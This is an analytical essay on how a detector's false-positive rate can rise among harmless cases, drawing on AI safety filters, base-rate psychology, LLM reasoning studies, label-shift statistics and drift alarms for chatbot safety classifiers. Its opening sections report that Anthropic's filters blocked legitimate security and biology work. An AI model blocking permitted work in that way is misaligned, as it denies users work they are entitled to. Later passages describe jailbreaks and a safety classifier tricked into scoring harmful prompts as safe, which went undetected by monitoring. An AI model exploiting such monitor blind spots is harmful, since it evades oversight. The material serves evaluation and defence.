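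In August, Anthropic reduced the blocks by making the filter better at telling requests apart. It rewrote the rules that define which biology questions are dangerous, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the filter. It also checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful requests and professional research. Raising the filter's threshold instead would have let through more requests of every kind.

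The September figure partly reflects a change of policy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the company had begun to let users look for software flaws, though not write exploits for them. Blocking such searches had been correct under the old rule, so some of the reduction came from changing what the filter was meant to block, as when Meta relaxed its rule on "shaheed".

Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports separate reductions for November of about 60% in security blocks and 40% in biology blocks. If these were the only two kinds of block, about three-quarters of the earlier blocks must have concerned security. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

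Together, these large reductions suggest that many of the original blocks were unnecessary. But none of the figures is a false-positive rate. A 60% reduction could mean that the filter went from blocking 50% of defenders' requests to blocking 20%, or from 5% to 2%.

The company has published one indirect measure of how much the filter hinders users. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work, while the same model with Mythos's looser safeguards scored 60.9%. When the filter intervened on a security task in this test, a weaker model finished the task. The five-point difference is an average, so the drop was probably concentrated in the tasks the filter interrupted and could be much larger for someone who does security work all day.

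### Two versions of one model

Since the request alone doesn't show who is asking, companies have begun to check the user. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it reserved high-risk security uses for vetted professionals, according to Fortune (2026). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how Anthropic applied the same idea to whole products by releasing one underlying model in two versions. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong filters for security and biology, while organisations in security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

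Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. It passes blocked security requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and blocked biology requests to Opus 5.

If attackers rarely pass vetting, a request for an exploit from a vetted user is very likely to be harmless, and the company can answer it. Vetting also raises the precision of the filter on the public version, because defenders move to the vetted version. Suppose the public version receives 10,000 requests for exploits a month, 100 of them from attackers. A filter that blocks all 10,000 has a precision of 1%. If defenders then send 90% of their requests to the vetted version and no attacker gets in, the public version receives 990 requests from defenders and 100 from attackers, and the same filter has a precision of 9%.

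How well this works depends on who can get vetted. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, though Anthropic was working with the government to widen access. An independent researcher or a small company abroad had the same need to test software but had to use the public version. Attackers may also steal a vetted user's account, and a vetted employee may misuse one. Proof of identity doesn't establish good intentions, which is also a limit of signed requests from shopping agents.

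Anthropic also offers a narrower route that restricts the task instead of the user. Business customers outside the vetting programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they are fixed. They get the stronger model's help with defence, but a penetration tester who needs a working exploit still has to apply for vetted access.

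## How people and language models handle base rates

People such as nurses, content moderators and council officials have to decide how seriously to take a flag. Psychologists have studied such judgements for more than fifty years, mostly by testing whether people allow for how rare the problem being flagged is. A benign shift instead raises the question of whether people consider how common the warning sign is among harmless cases. Fewer experiments address this question, and tests of language models have largely omitted it.

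### Engineers, doctors and taxis

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 people that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer. One man, Jack, was careful and conservative, took no interest in politics, and liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

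The first group's prior odds were 3 to 7 and the second group's were 7 to 3, which is 5.4 times as high, so the second group's odds should have been 5.4 times the first group's for every description. If the first group gave a man a 50% chance of being an engineer, the second should have given him 84%. The average estimates were 50% and 55%.

The participants used the proportions correctly when they had no description of a man, answering 30% and 70%. But when they read that Dick was an able man whose colleagues liked him, which fitted both professions equally well, the median answer was 50% in both groups. The description had a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should have left the answers at 30% and 70%. A benign shift can also move a warning sign's likelihood ratio towards 1. A reviewer who reasoned as the participants did would then give an uninformative flag a 50% chance of being right, however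 rare harm was.

Kahneman and Tversky also tested whether people rely less on evidence when they know it is poor. Participants read short descriptions of schoolboys and ranked nine fields by how likely each boy was to be studying them years later. One group was told that such predictions were right about 55% of the time, and the other that they were right about 27% of the time. The second group should have paid more attention to how many students each field had, but their rankings followed the sizes of the fields hardly any better than the first group's. They gave their first choices a 56% chance of being right, compared with 70% in the first group, but this was still about twice the accuracy they had been told to expect.

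Doctors make similar mistakes. In *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman describe a question that Casscells and colleagues gave to 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School in 1978. The respondents had to estimate the chance that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, when the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a false-positive rate of 5%. If the test never misses a case, 1,000 people will include one sick person and about 50 healthy people who test positive, so the answer is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 gave this answer, and almost half said 95%.

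That answer probably comes from subtracting the false-positive rate from 100%. If so, these doctors noticed the rate but mistook the share of healthy people who test positive for the share of positive results that are wrong. If the false-positive rate rose to 30%, the same reasoning would give 70%, but the correct answer would be 0.3%.

The best-known puzzle concerns a hit-and-run accident at night. In a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue, a witness says that the cab was blue. The court has tested him in similar conditions and found that he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. The odds that the cab was blue are

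(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.85 × 0.20) = 12/17

which is a probability of 12 out of 29, or 41%. The usual answer is 80%, the same as the witness's accuracy.

Tversky and Kahneman asked another group how likely the witness was to say "blue". The usual answer was 15%, but the correct answer is 29%, because out of 100 cabs he would call 12 blue cabs and 17 green cabs "blue". People had expected his reports to match the share of blue cabs, which does not account for false alarms. Someone who expects a detector's flags to match the share of harmful cases is likely to interpret a rise in flags as a rise in harm.

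People gave the base rate more weight when it suggested a cause. In one version of the puzzle, the two companies were the same size, but green cabs were involved in 85% of accidents. The arithmetic was the same, but the median answer fell from 80% to 60%, presumably because the green company's drivers now seemed reckless.

### A correct base rate with an outdated false-positive rate

Base-rate neglect is a mistake about the odds beforehand. People can also get the likelihood ratio wrong, by failing to ask how often the evidence appears when nothing is amiss. In the first worked example, the benign shift raised the feature's rate among harmless cases from 2% to 30%. Three people might judge a flag from that detector as follows:

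| How the person judges a flag | Chance of harm, before the shift | Chance of harm, after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct figures throughout | 29% | 2.6% |
| Ignores how rare harm is and starts from even odds | 98% | 73% |
| Knows that harm is rare but keeps using the old false-positive rate | 29% | 29% |

Teaching people about base rates doesn't protect them against a benign shift. The person in the last row takes the base rate into account, and her answer is exactly right before the shift. Afterwards it is eleven times too high, though her arithmetic is correct. The person who starts from even odds is further from the right answer both times, but he can tell that the flag has become weaker.

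### Asking only one island

Psychologists have studied the failure to look at the other group as *pseudodiagnosticity*, the tendency to choose evidence that can't distinguish between two explanations and draw a conclusion from it. The name comes from a 1979 experiment. *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity* (Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues, 1981) reports a repeat of that experiment with 167 psychology students.

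The students imagined finding an old pot on a dive. It had a wide mouth and a curved handle, and it came from either Coral Island or Shell Island. Each island had exported about 1,000 pots, so the odds beforehand were even and base-rate neglect could not affect the answer. Each student could make two phone calls, each to learn what percentage of one island's pots had one of the features.

| | Coral Island | Shell Island |
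|---|---|---|
| Wide mouth | 61% | 66% |
| Curved handle | 52% | 58% |

Both features slightly favour Shell Island. But a student who looks up both features only for Coral Island will learn that most of its pots have wide mouths and most have curved handles, and will probably choose Coral. To compare the islands, she needs figures for the same feature from both, just as evaluating a detector requires its false-positive rate as well as its sensitivity.

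On the first of four such problems, only 20% of the students in the control group asked about the same feature for both islands. By the fourth, 33% did. After each problem, the researchers told the students whether they had named the right island, which often reinforced the habit of asking unhelpful questions. All 41 students in that group who asked unhelpful questions on the third problem but happened to name the right island asked unhelpful questions again on the fourth.

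Another group had to uncover a third percentage after each answer, and this always completed one proper comparison. The share of these students who asked helpful questions rose from 26% to 71%. Those who had asked unhelpful questions were much more likely to change what they asked if they had also got the answer wrong. These results suggest that a reviewer could keep relying on an outdated warning sign because it will still catch some harmful cases.

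Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009), in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, deny that these experiments reveal a bias. In the standard version, participants see one percentage and may choose one more. Someone who knows that 80% of Coral's pots have curved handles, and knows nothing about Shell's, can reasonably guess that Shell's figure is lower. Coral's figure is therefore already some evidence for Coral, and a second high figure from Coral would add to it. Crupi and colleagues calculate that most people's choices fit a sensible strategy for finding the right answer. They conclude only that the experiments don't distinguish good reasoning from bad, not that people are good at this.

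This defence of the participants is convincing, but it holds only if their guess about the unseen percentage was reasonable. The experimenters used pots and invented diseases so that nobody would have reason to expect a particular figure. The operator of a detector expects a low one, because the feature was rare among harmless cases when the builders tested the detector. After a benign shift that expectation is wrong, so looking at the harmless cases helps her far more than it helped the students.

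### Objections to the base-rate experiments

Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank wrote that the central question had become when and why people neglect base rates, rather than whether they do. This depends partly on how the numbers are presented. In an example from *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, 1% of women who attend a screening have breast cancer. The mammogram is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. Most people find it hard to combine these percentages, but the problem is easier with counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, while about 95 of the other 990 also test positive. So 8 of the about 103 women who test positive have cancer, or about 8%.

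Counts like these are called *natural frequencies*. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found in 1995 that using natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers from about one in six to nearly half. Researchers have argued ever since about why they work, but according to *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, they generally agree that it helps to make clear how the groups fit inside one another.

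Natural frequencies also help people remember the harmless cases, because the 95 false alarms appear next to the 8 correct results. But they can go out of date, just as percentages can. If the false-positive rate rose to 30%, there would be 297 false alarms, and a leaflet that still listed 95 would mislead patients even if it explained the calculation clearly.

Koehler objected in 1996 that real base rates are often ambiguous. In the cab problem, the base rate could be the share of blue cabs among all cabs, among cabs on the road at night or among cabs in accidents. Base rates also depend on definitions, as with the different rates of sepsis in Michigan and Colorado. A person who doesn't use the base rate she is given may doubt that it applies. The false-positive rate is also ambiguous, because it depends on which harmless people one counts.

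People also do better when they learn a base rate through experience. Tversky and Kahneman note that a base rate has more effect when people make many judgements with it, especially if they find out whether they were right. Dixon's *'There's a lot of it about'* describes something similar in family doctors, who see a great deal of discomfort and little serious disease, and have developed strategies that conflict with the norms of hospital medicine. But such experience is specific to the setting where the doctor gained it. A specialist who moves into family practice goes through a benign shift, because symptoms that often meant serious disease among her referred patients are now common among people who have little wrong with them.

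Birnbaum objected in 1983 that a witness's accuracy may itself depend on the base rate. A witness who knows that blue cabs are rare might say "blue" only when he is fairly sure. Suppose the court tested him with equal numbers of each colour, and his impressions of blue and green cabs follow bell curves with the same spread. He would then make the fewest mistakes in a city with 15% blue cabs by calling only about 42% of the blue cabs blue, and 3% of the green ones. The likelihood ratio of his report would rise from 4 to 14, and the probability that the cab was blue would be 71%, which is much nearer to the usual answer of 80% than to 41%. Birnbaum was right that a person's error rates aren't fixed, but the puzzle states that the court tested the witness in the same circumstances as on the night of the accident, so 41% is still the more natural answer.

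Real people may adjust in the opposite direction. In 2018, the psychologist David Levari and his colleagues showed people a long series of dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. For some participants, the share of blue dots gradually fell from 50% to 6%. These participants began calling dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers warned them about the effect or paid them to resist it. Participants who looked for threatening faces or unethical research proposals also widened their definitions as real examples became rare.

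Birnbaum's ideal witness becomes more cautious about calling a cab blue as blue cabs become rare, whereas Levari's participants became less cautious as their targets became rare. If human reviewers behave like those participants, their false-positive rate will rise as harm becomes rarer, even though harmless cases look the same as before. Precision then falls both because there is less harm to find and because the reviewers have unknowingly lowered their threshold.

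### Language models on puzzles with stated numbers

Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, gave six models a version of the engineers and lawyers experiment. The group consisted of 75 computer science professors and 25 humanities professors, or the reverse, so the odds that a given person was a computer scientist should have been nine times as high with 75 computer scientists as with 25. When the description suited neither field in particular, four of the models came close to that ratio. When it suited a computer scientist, OpenAI's GPT-4o's estimates were 78% and 74% for the two groups, which makes the odds only 1.25 times as high. When the description fitted one of the fields, no model's odds differed between the groups by a factor of more than 2.6.

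The models could do the arithmetic, because the leading ones did well on puzzles that supplied every number. Changing "indicate" to "compute" in the question about the professor could be enough to make them apply Bayes' rule. They had more trouble when they had to recall the numbers themselves. When Li and Rui asked GPT-4o directly, it put the share of graduate students in agriculture and veterinary science at 2% to 4%. When judging whether a particular student was in that field, it used figures between 10% and 30%. *CogBias* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do and natural frequencies reduced the problem in language models too.

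*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) reports five experiments with more than 5,000 trials on GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The versions tested date from August 2024 and February 2025, so both were old when the study appeared in September 2026, and the results are a poor guide to current models.

In the first experiment, a man and a woman work at a hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then revised it after learning that one of the two had performed surgery. They also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. Vitali and Banaji used these percentages to calculate the revised estimate that Bayes' rule required, and both models came close to it, as people had in an earlier study.

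This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the task hardly tested whether the models could use a base rate. In at least 99% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero. If that were true, anyone who had performed surgery would have to be the doctor, whatever the base rate. The zero estimates are also a bad sign for detecting a benign shift, because they imply that the evidence never occurs in the other group. People in the earlier study tended to accept that some nurses perform surgery.

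In a later experiment, the models solved a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant. They then read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and about a person who said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. The models rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. GPT-4o's median rating was 2 on every scale and Claude's was 1, while people's medians were 3 or 4. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used base rates in the same way. But if nurses never perform surgery, as the models had maintained in the first experiment, the man and the woman are both certainly doctors and the statement is false. The low accuracy ratings may therefore be consistent with the models' earlier figures.

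### When the model has to supply the comparison

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure how far models bend towards a user's opinion. They ask a model how likely an outcome is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome happened and if it didn't. They then compare the model's conclusion with the one its estimates imply. This can show whether a model disregards its own estimate of how common the evidence is when the outcome doesn't happen, but not whether that estimate is right, so the person in the earlier table who keeps using the old false-positive rate would get a perfect score.

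*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including the more recent Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, on a task in which they had to gather the evidence themselves. Each model experimented on a simulated organism with 20 genes to identify a hidden fault. When other faults could at first have explained the symptoms, 91% of sessions included an experiment whose result distinguished the true fault from one of the others. The models named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions.

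To find out why, the researchers gave all seven models the same 43 experimental records. The models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time when a record came with two possible causes and the result each one predicted for every experiment, but only 51% to 74% of the time when they had to work out the predictions themselves. Working out what each rival cause predicts is like phoning the second island, because both show what one would see if the other explanation were true.

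The models also often failed to recognise uninformative evidence. In another test, two causes predicted almost the same result, so the experiment could not show which was responsible. The models recognised this in only 30% to 53% of cases and usually picked the cause whose prediction was numerically closer. People made a similar mistake with Dick's uninformative description. These percentages probably don't apply to fraud or phishing, because predicting how a network of genes will behave is harder than estimating how often honest customers do something.

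Repeating evidence can also affect a model's diagnosis. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) compared two versions of the same medical cases, one that repeated clinical evidence and one padded with irrelevant text. Neither addition contained new diagnostic information, but the models' next diagnosis differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons.

### Stated puzzles and unannounced changes

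None of these experiments makes a feature more common among harmless cases without telling the model. A model that solves the cab problem might still miss such a change, because the puzzle supplies the false-positive rate and the model only has to combine it with the other numbers. In a real deployment, the model would have to doubt a figure that used to be right and look for a new one. Models may struggle to do this, since Gogleva and colleagues' models did much worse once they had to supply the comparison themselves, but that result doesn't test the ability directly.

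A direct test could use two streams of cases based on the first worked example. In both, the share of cases with the feature would rise from 2.8% to 30.5% partway through, without any announcement. The cause would be a benign shift in the first stream and a rise in harmful cases from 1% to 36.5% of the total in the second. A case with the feature would then have a 2.6% chance of being harmful in the first stream and a 96% chance in the second. The model would also need an audit sample to tell the streams apart. A model that detected what had changed would give very different answers for the two streams, while one that only applied Bayes' rule to the original figures would answer 29% for both.

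## How a system can tell that the harmless population has changed

Counting flags would not distinguish the two streams in that test, so an operator, or an AI agent that runs the detector, needs other evidence to tell a benign shift from a rise in harm. The best evidence is the true status of some of the cases, and a few dozen are enough for a shift this large.

### Why the flag rate is not enough

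The *flag rate* is the share of all cases that a detector flags, harmful and harmless together:

flag rate = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

During testing, the share of all cases showing the warning sign was 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.02, or 2.8%. After the sign became more common among harmless cases, the share rose to 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.30, or 30.5%.

The operator observes only the total. She can rule out a change in sensitivity as the sole cause, because a detector that caught every harmful case would still flag only 3% of cases. But many combinations of base rate and false-positive rate fit the new total equally well. With sensitivity still at 80%, each row of this table gives a flag rate of 30.5%:

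| Base rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 25% | 26% |
| 20% | 18% | 52% |
| 36.5% | 2% | 96% |

The flag rate can also stay the same while precision falls sharply. If harmful cases disappeared and the false-positive rate rose from 2% to 2.8%, the detector would still flag about 2,780 cases in 100,000, all of them harmless.

### The standard correction

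Statisticians have a standard way to estimate a new base rate from unlabelled cases. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, describe it as already established. The operator takes the sensitivity and false-positive rate from testing and solves the flag-rate equation for the base rate:

base rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

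For the example this gives (0.305 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 36.5%, although the true base rate is still 1%.

The formula works if the operator enters the right false-positive rate, since (0.305 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) is 1%. The mistake is the label-shift assumption that harmful and harmless cases each look as they did in testing. Here, harmless cases now show the feature 15 times as often.

Saerens and colleagues also proposed a method that uses the old base rate to calculate each new case's chance of being harmful, takes the average as the new base rate, and repeats. In the example, the estimate climbs from 1% to 8.9%, then 26%, 33% and 35%, and settles at 36.5%. An operator who assumed covariate shift would get 8.9%, and each later step moves the estimate further from the truth.

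Both methods do reasonably well when their assumption holds. Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on equal numbers of two artificial classes, then applied it to data in which one class made up 10%. The stepwise method estimated this share at 14.7%, and the older method estimated it at 18.1%. Adjusting the network's outputs with the stepwise estimate raised its accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%.

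*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extended the older method to modern classifiers with complicated inputs such as images. Lipton, Wang and Smola imagine a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, trained when 0.1% of patients had it. For months it reports pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients, then in January the figure jumps to 5%. They suspect that the true rate is even higher, because the program was trained when cases were rare. Their inference is sensible if there is an outbreak, but a new X-ray machine that made healthy lungs look cloudy could also produce the 5%.

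A significance test has the same problem. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under the label-shift assumption that each class looks the same as before, the mix of a classifier's outputs changes only if the base rate does. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) relies on the same reasoning. An operator who runs such a test after a benign shift will find strong evidence that harm has become more common, and more data will make that evidence look stronger. Newer estimators, such as the one in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), still make the label-shift assumption.

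### What graded scores can reveal

A detector's graded scores sometimes let an operator reject the label-shift explanation. Take the earlier example in which the scores of each class follow a bell curve and all the harmless scores rise. In testing, half of the harmless cases scored below a certain value. If harm had risen to 36.5% and nothing else had changed, 32% of all cases would still score below that value. After the benign shift only 6% do, so the operator can tell that the harmless cases have changed.

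This check fails if the extra false alarms come from a group of harmless cases that score just like harmful ones, because a rise in harm would produce exactly the same scores. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. They study classifiers that return several possible labels when unsure, and ask whether one can set a separate threshold for each class in a new deployment without any labels from it. They construct two possible deployments with identical inputs, where a certain group of cases belongs to the class in question in only one of them. The two deployments need different thresholds, but no amount of unlabelled data can show which one is real.

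The proof covers the worst case, and an operator who knows something about the shift may do better. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* assumes that each class consists of subgroups that look the same as before but whose shares change. This assumption would suit Fawcett and Flach's phone company, whose mix of business users and teenagers may change, but it would not have suited hospitals in April 2020, because the old data had no subgroup of COVID-19 patients.

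### Checking thirty flags

An audit sample supplies the missing information. Suppose reviewers choose 30 flagged cases at random and find out which are harmful. If precision were still 29%, they would expect eight or nine. The chance of finding two or fewer would be

0.712³⁰ + 30 × 0.288 × 0.712²⁹ + 435 × 0.288² × 0.712²⁸ ≈ 0.003

where 0.288 is the old precision before rounding and 435 is the number of ways to choose two cases from 30. So a result this low would occur about 0.3% of the time if precision hadn't changed. At the true precision of 2.6%, it occurs 96% of the time. If harm had really risen to 36.5%, about 29 of the 30 cases would be harmful, so reviewers could hardly confuse the two explanations.

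The same 30 cases also show that the false-positive rate has risen. If one of them is harmful, the operator can be 95% confident that precision is below 15%, so at least 85% of flags are false. Since flags make up 30.5% of all cases, at least 26% of all cases are harmless and flagged. The false-positive rate must be at least that high, because it is the number of those cases divided by the number of harmless cases rather than all cases.

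Detecting smaller changes requires checking far more flags. The operator would need to check about 2,000 flags to have an 80% chance of noticing that precision had fallen by 2.5 percentage points, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. Han and colleagues find the same pattern for their thresholds: halving the permitted error requires about four times as many labels per class.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and these matter more when harm is rare. If they wrongly call 5% of harmless flagged cases harmful, a precision of 2.6% will look like 7.5%. When Meta measures its precision, it sometimes has two people label the same post, and a third settles disagreements. Using several reviewers helps with careless mistakes, but not if they all misunderstand the same dialect.

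### Why unflagged cases need checking too

An audit of flags doesn't show how much harm the detector misses. The 800 harmful cases among the flags could be 80% of 1,000 harmful cases or 40% of 2,000, and precision would be almost the same. If the operator checks only flagged cases, she knows only about the harmful cases the detector caught, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%.

Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea to Begg and Greenes, who showed in 1983 that a test's measured accuracy can be wrong when doctors give the definitive test to only some patients, usually those who already look ill. Machine-learning researchers call the wider problem *selective labels*, where an earlier decision determines which cases anyone learns the truth about.

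*Argo-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that analyse company data, includes an example in which we know which couriers were stealing orders because the company is simulated. A fraud system had warned 659 couriers in the first half of the year and deactivated 203 of them, of whom 199 were thieves. But 254 of the 456 it had not deactivated were also thieves. Deactivation was therefore 98% precise but caught only 44% of the thieves who had received a warning.

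OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to decide which of a later group of couriers to deactivate. It treated earlier deactivations and thefts confirmed by staff as the true record of who had stolen. Its models reached an AUROC of 0.932 against those labels, which mostly shows that they could predict the old decisions. Astra's prompt had recommended the labels, so the example doesn't show that it would have chosen them unprompted, and Astra did describe them as proxies in its note.

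Random checks of unflagged cases can take a lot of work and reveal little. After the benign shift, 200 harmful cases remain among the 69,500 that the detector doesn't flag, or about one in 350. If reviewers check 299 and find none, the operator can be 95% confident that no more than 1% are harmful. But 1% of 69,500 is 695 missed cases, so the detector's sensitivity could still be as low as 54%. Reviewers also make mistakes. Among 1,000 unflagged cases, about three are harmful, and reviewers who misjudge 1% of harmless cases will wrongly label about ten others as harmful.

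*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between catching fraud and learning about it. An insurer that investigates only the claims its model already suspects may never discover a new kind of fraud. In the running example, reviewers now find only one harmful case per 38 flags, so moving 30 reviews from flagged to unflagged cases gives up less than one harmful case they would have found. Before the shift, when they found one per 3.5 flags, the same move would have given up eight or nine.

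### When blocking destroys the evidence

Some detectors block the cases they flag, which can make it impossible to learn whether the flags were correct. A cardholder will probably dispute a fraudulent payment, but if a shop declines an order, there is no payment to dispute, whether or not the customer was a thief. Stripe's guide to testing fraud rules says merchants "have no way of knowing" which blocked charges would have been fraudulent.

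How much evidence survives depends on what makes a case harmful. A filter can keep a blocked email so that a reviewer can check it for a disguised link, and a moderator can reread a removed post. But the harm from a bad loan comes later, and it never happens if the bank refuses the loan. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) contrasts refused loans with cryptocurrency tokens that a trading program declines to buy, whose prices anyone can still watch. Chatbot requests fall in between, because a company can reread a blocked request for an exploit but can't see what the user would have done with the answer.

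A hospital alert can have an effect similar to blocking. If a nurse responds to a correct sepsis alert and early antibiotics prevent organ damage, the patient's record may look like that of someone who never had sepsis. An audit based on the final diagnosis would then count the alert as false.

A benign shift is particularly hard to notice when a system blocks the cases that would reveal it. A shop that declines every order from an AI agent will receive no payment complaints about those orders and no examples of honest ones. If it later retrains its model on completed payments, the model still won't learn that honest customers use agents.

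In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat describes how Stripe dealt with this by adding randomness to its decisions. Suppose a payment company would normally block 30,500 payments but lets through a random 1% of them. If eight of those 305 payments prove fraudulent, the company can multiply by 100 and estimate that about 800 of the 30,500 were. The share it lets through can also vary with the score. If the company lets through one in ten payments that score just above the threshold and one in 100 of those that score highest, it must count each payment from the first group as ten and each from the second as 100.

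A system should never let cases through at random when one mistake could be catastrophic. A chatbot company can't answer a random share of requests for help with a biological weapon, so it has to rely on experts to judge the blocked requests.

Even when a payment goes through, Leest and colleagues point out, a company may learn that it was fraudulent only after an investigation, a customer's report or a later dispute. In a Stripe talk published by InfoQ, the speaker imagined a model that Stripe had checked on payments from October and switched on about two months later. By 10 January, a merchant was complaining that the model blocked customers the merchant knew to be good. Stripe couldn't tell from the October results whether the merchant was right.

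### Alarms that need no labels

While they wait for labels, operators can monitor the detector's scores. A *drift alarm* compares recent scores with a stored set from an earlier period and goes off if the two differ too much. Many use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = the largest value, over all scores x, of |recent share at or below x − earlier share at or below x|

For a yes/no detector, D is simply the change in the flag rate. In the running example it is 30.5% − 2.8%, or 0.28.

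Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested such an alarm on four classifiers that look for harmful prompts to chatbots. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a different kind, such as reworded harmful requests or real jailbreaks. The alarm compared the most recent 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. Leong set the threshold by running the alarm on 50 streams without any change and choosing a value of D that only about 3% of them exceeded.

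Leong tested 800 combinations of classifier, kind of change, window size and random order, and counted 694 (87%) as successes. A run succeeded if the alarm went off after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream of harmless prompts. The alarm eventually went off in all 800 runs, but in the other 106 it went off too early, on the harmless stream, or both.

The alarm was quick, taking about 40 prompts on average to react with the shorter window. Across both windows, averages for each pairing of classifier and prompt type ranged from 24 prompts, for one small classifier on real jailbreaks, to 94, for the larger classifier Llama Guard on prompts in Singapore's colloquial English.

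False alarms occurred on 2% to 10% of the harmless 500-prompt streams, depending on the classifier. A chatbot that receives 100,000 prompts a day would process 200 such streams, so at the same rates it would have roughly 4 to 19 false alarms a day. The rates in real use could be higher, because Leong used some of the same prompts to set the thresholds and to measure these rates.

In a separate test on one classifier, Leong replaced the harmless prompts with a mixture that included creative writing, code and long conversations. False alarms rose from 4.3% of streams to 23.4%, then fell to 2.6% after Leong recalibrated the alarm on the mixture. These alarms counted as false because no harmful prompts had arrived, but the harmless prompts had changed, which an operator looking for a benign shift would want to know. Before the test, Leong removed the prompts that the classifier scored as unsafe,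 including 62% of the creative-writing prompts, so an unfiltered mixture would probably have set off more alarms.

An accident in the main test also suggests that the alarm can't distinguish the two kinds of change. One set of prompts hid a harmful request inside a long harmless text. The software cut every prompt to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in two-thirds of those prompts, but the alarm still went off promptly.

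The size of the stored sample can determine whether an alarm detects a benign shift. In one of Leong's comparisons, the threshold for D was 0.29 with 100 stored scores and 0.19 with 500. A yes/no detector with the running example's shift would produce an average D of 0.28, which is below the threshold for 100 scores and well above the threshold for 500.

### A change that the inputs don't show

Monitoring was much less successful in *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), which studied systems that act only when they are confident and otherwise decline. In one test, a model had to sort requests to a virtual assistant by what the user wanted. The researchers left the requests unchanged but turned some of the model's confident correct answers into errors, as if the right answer to the same request had changed. At a severity of 2.5%, the monitor detected the change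 within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of cases.

The monitor obtained labels for 5% of the traffic. If the 2,000 probes were requests, it had only about 100 labels, and the change would have added two or three errors among them. Chance alone often produces that many. The monitor also checked its results at 40 points, so it needed stronger evidence at each one to avoid false alarms from repeated checking.

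The two studies are compatible because they tested different changes:

| | Leong | Priye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The prompts, and so the scores | Whether the model's answers were right |
| Size of the change | All prompts after a certain point | A severity of 2.5% |
| Labels | None | 5% of traffic |
| Changes detected | 87%, with no alarm on the matching harmless stream | 11.3% within 2,000 probes |

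The inputs in the second study were the same before and after the change, so no drift alarm could have detected it from them. Leong's alarm similarly missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs when it monitored a classifier that attackers had tricked into scoring harmful prompts as safe, although the runs reused only 22 prompts.

A drift alarm can detect a large benign shift because the warning sign becomes more common, but it can't show that the new cases are harmless. That requires labels, and thirty may be enough when precision has fallen from 29% to 2.6%. Either method could miss a shift as small as the one Priye and colleagues tested for a long time, though a shift that small would also do less damage.

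### When an alarm doesn't matter

Many changes in the data don't affect a detector's accuracy. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, divided a set of card payments into an early period for training and four later ones. In each later period, between 54% and 70% of the features differed significantly from the training data, yet a fraud classifier trained on the early payments showed no significant loss of accuracy. Each period contained 59,054 payments, enough for a test to detect differences too small to matter.

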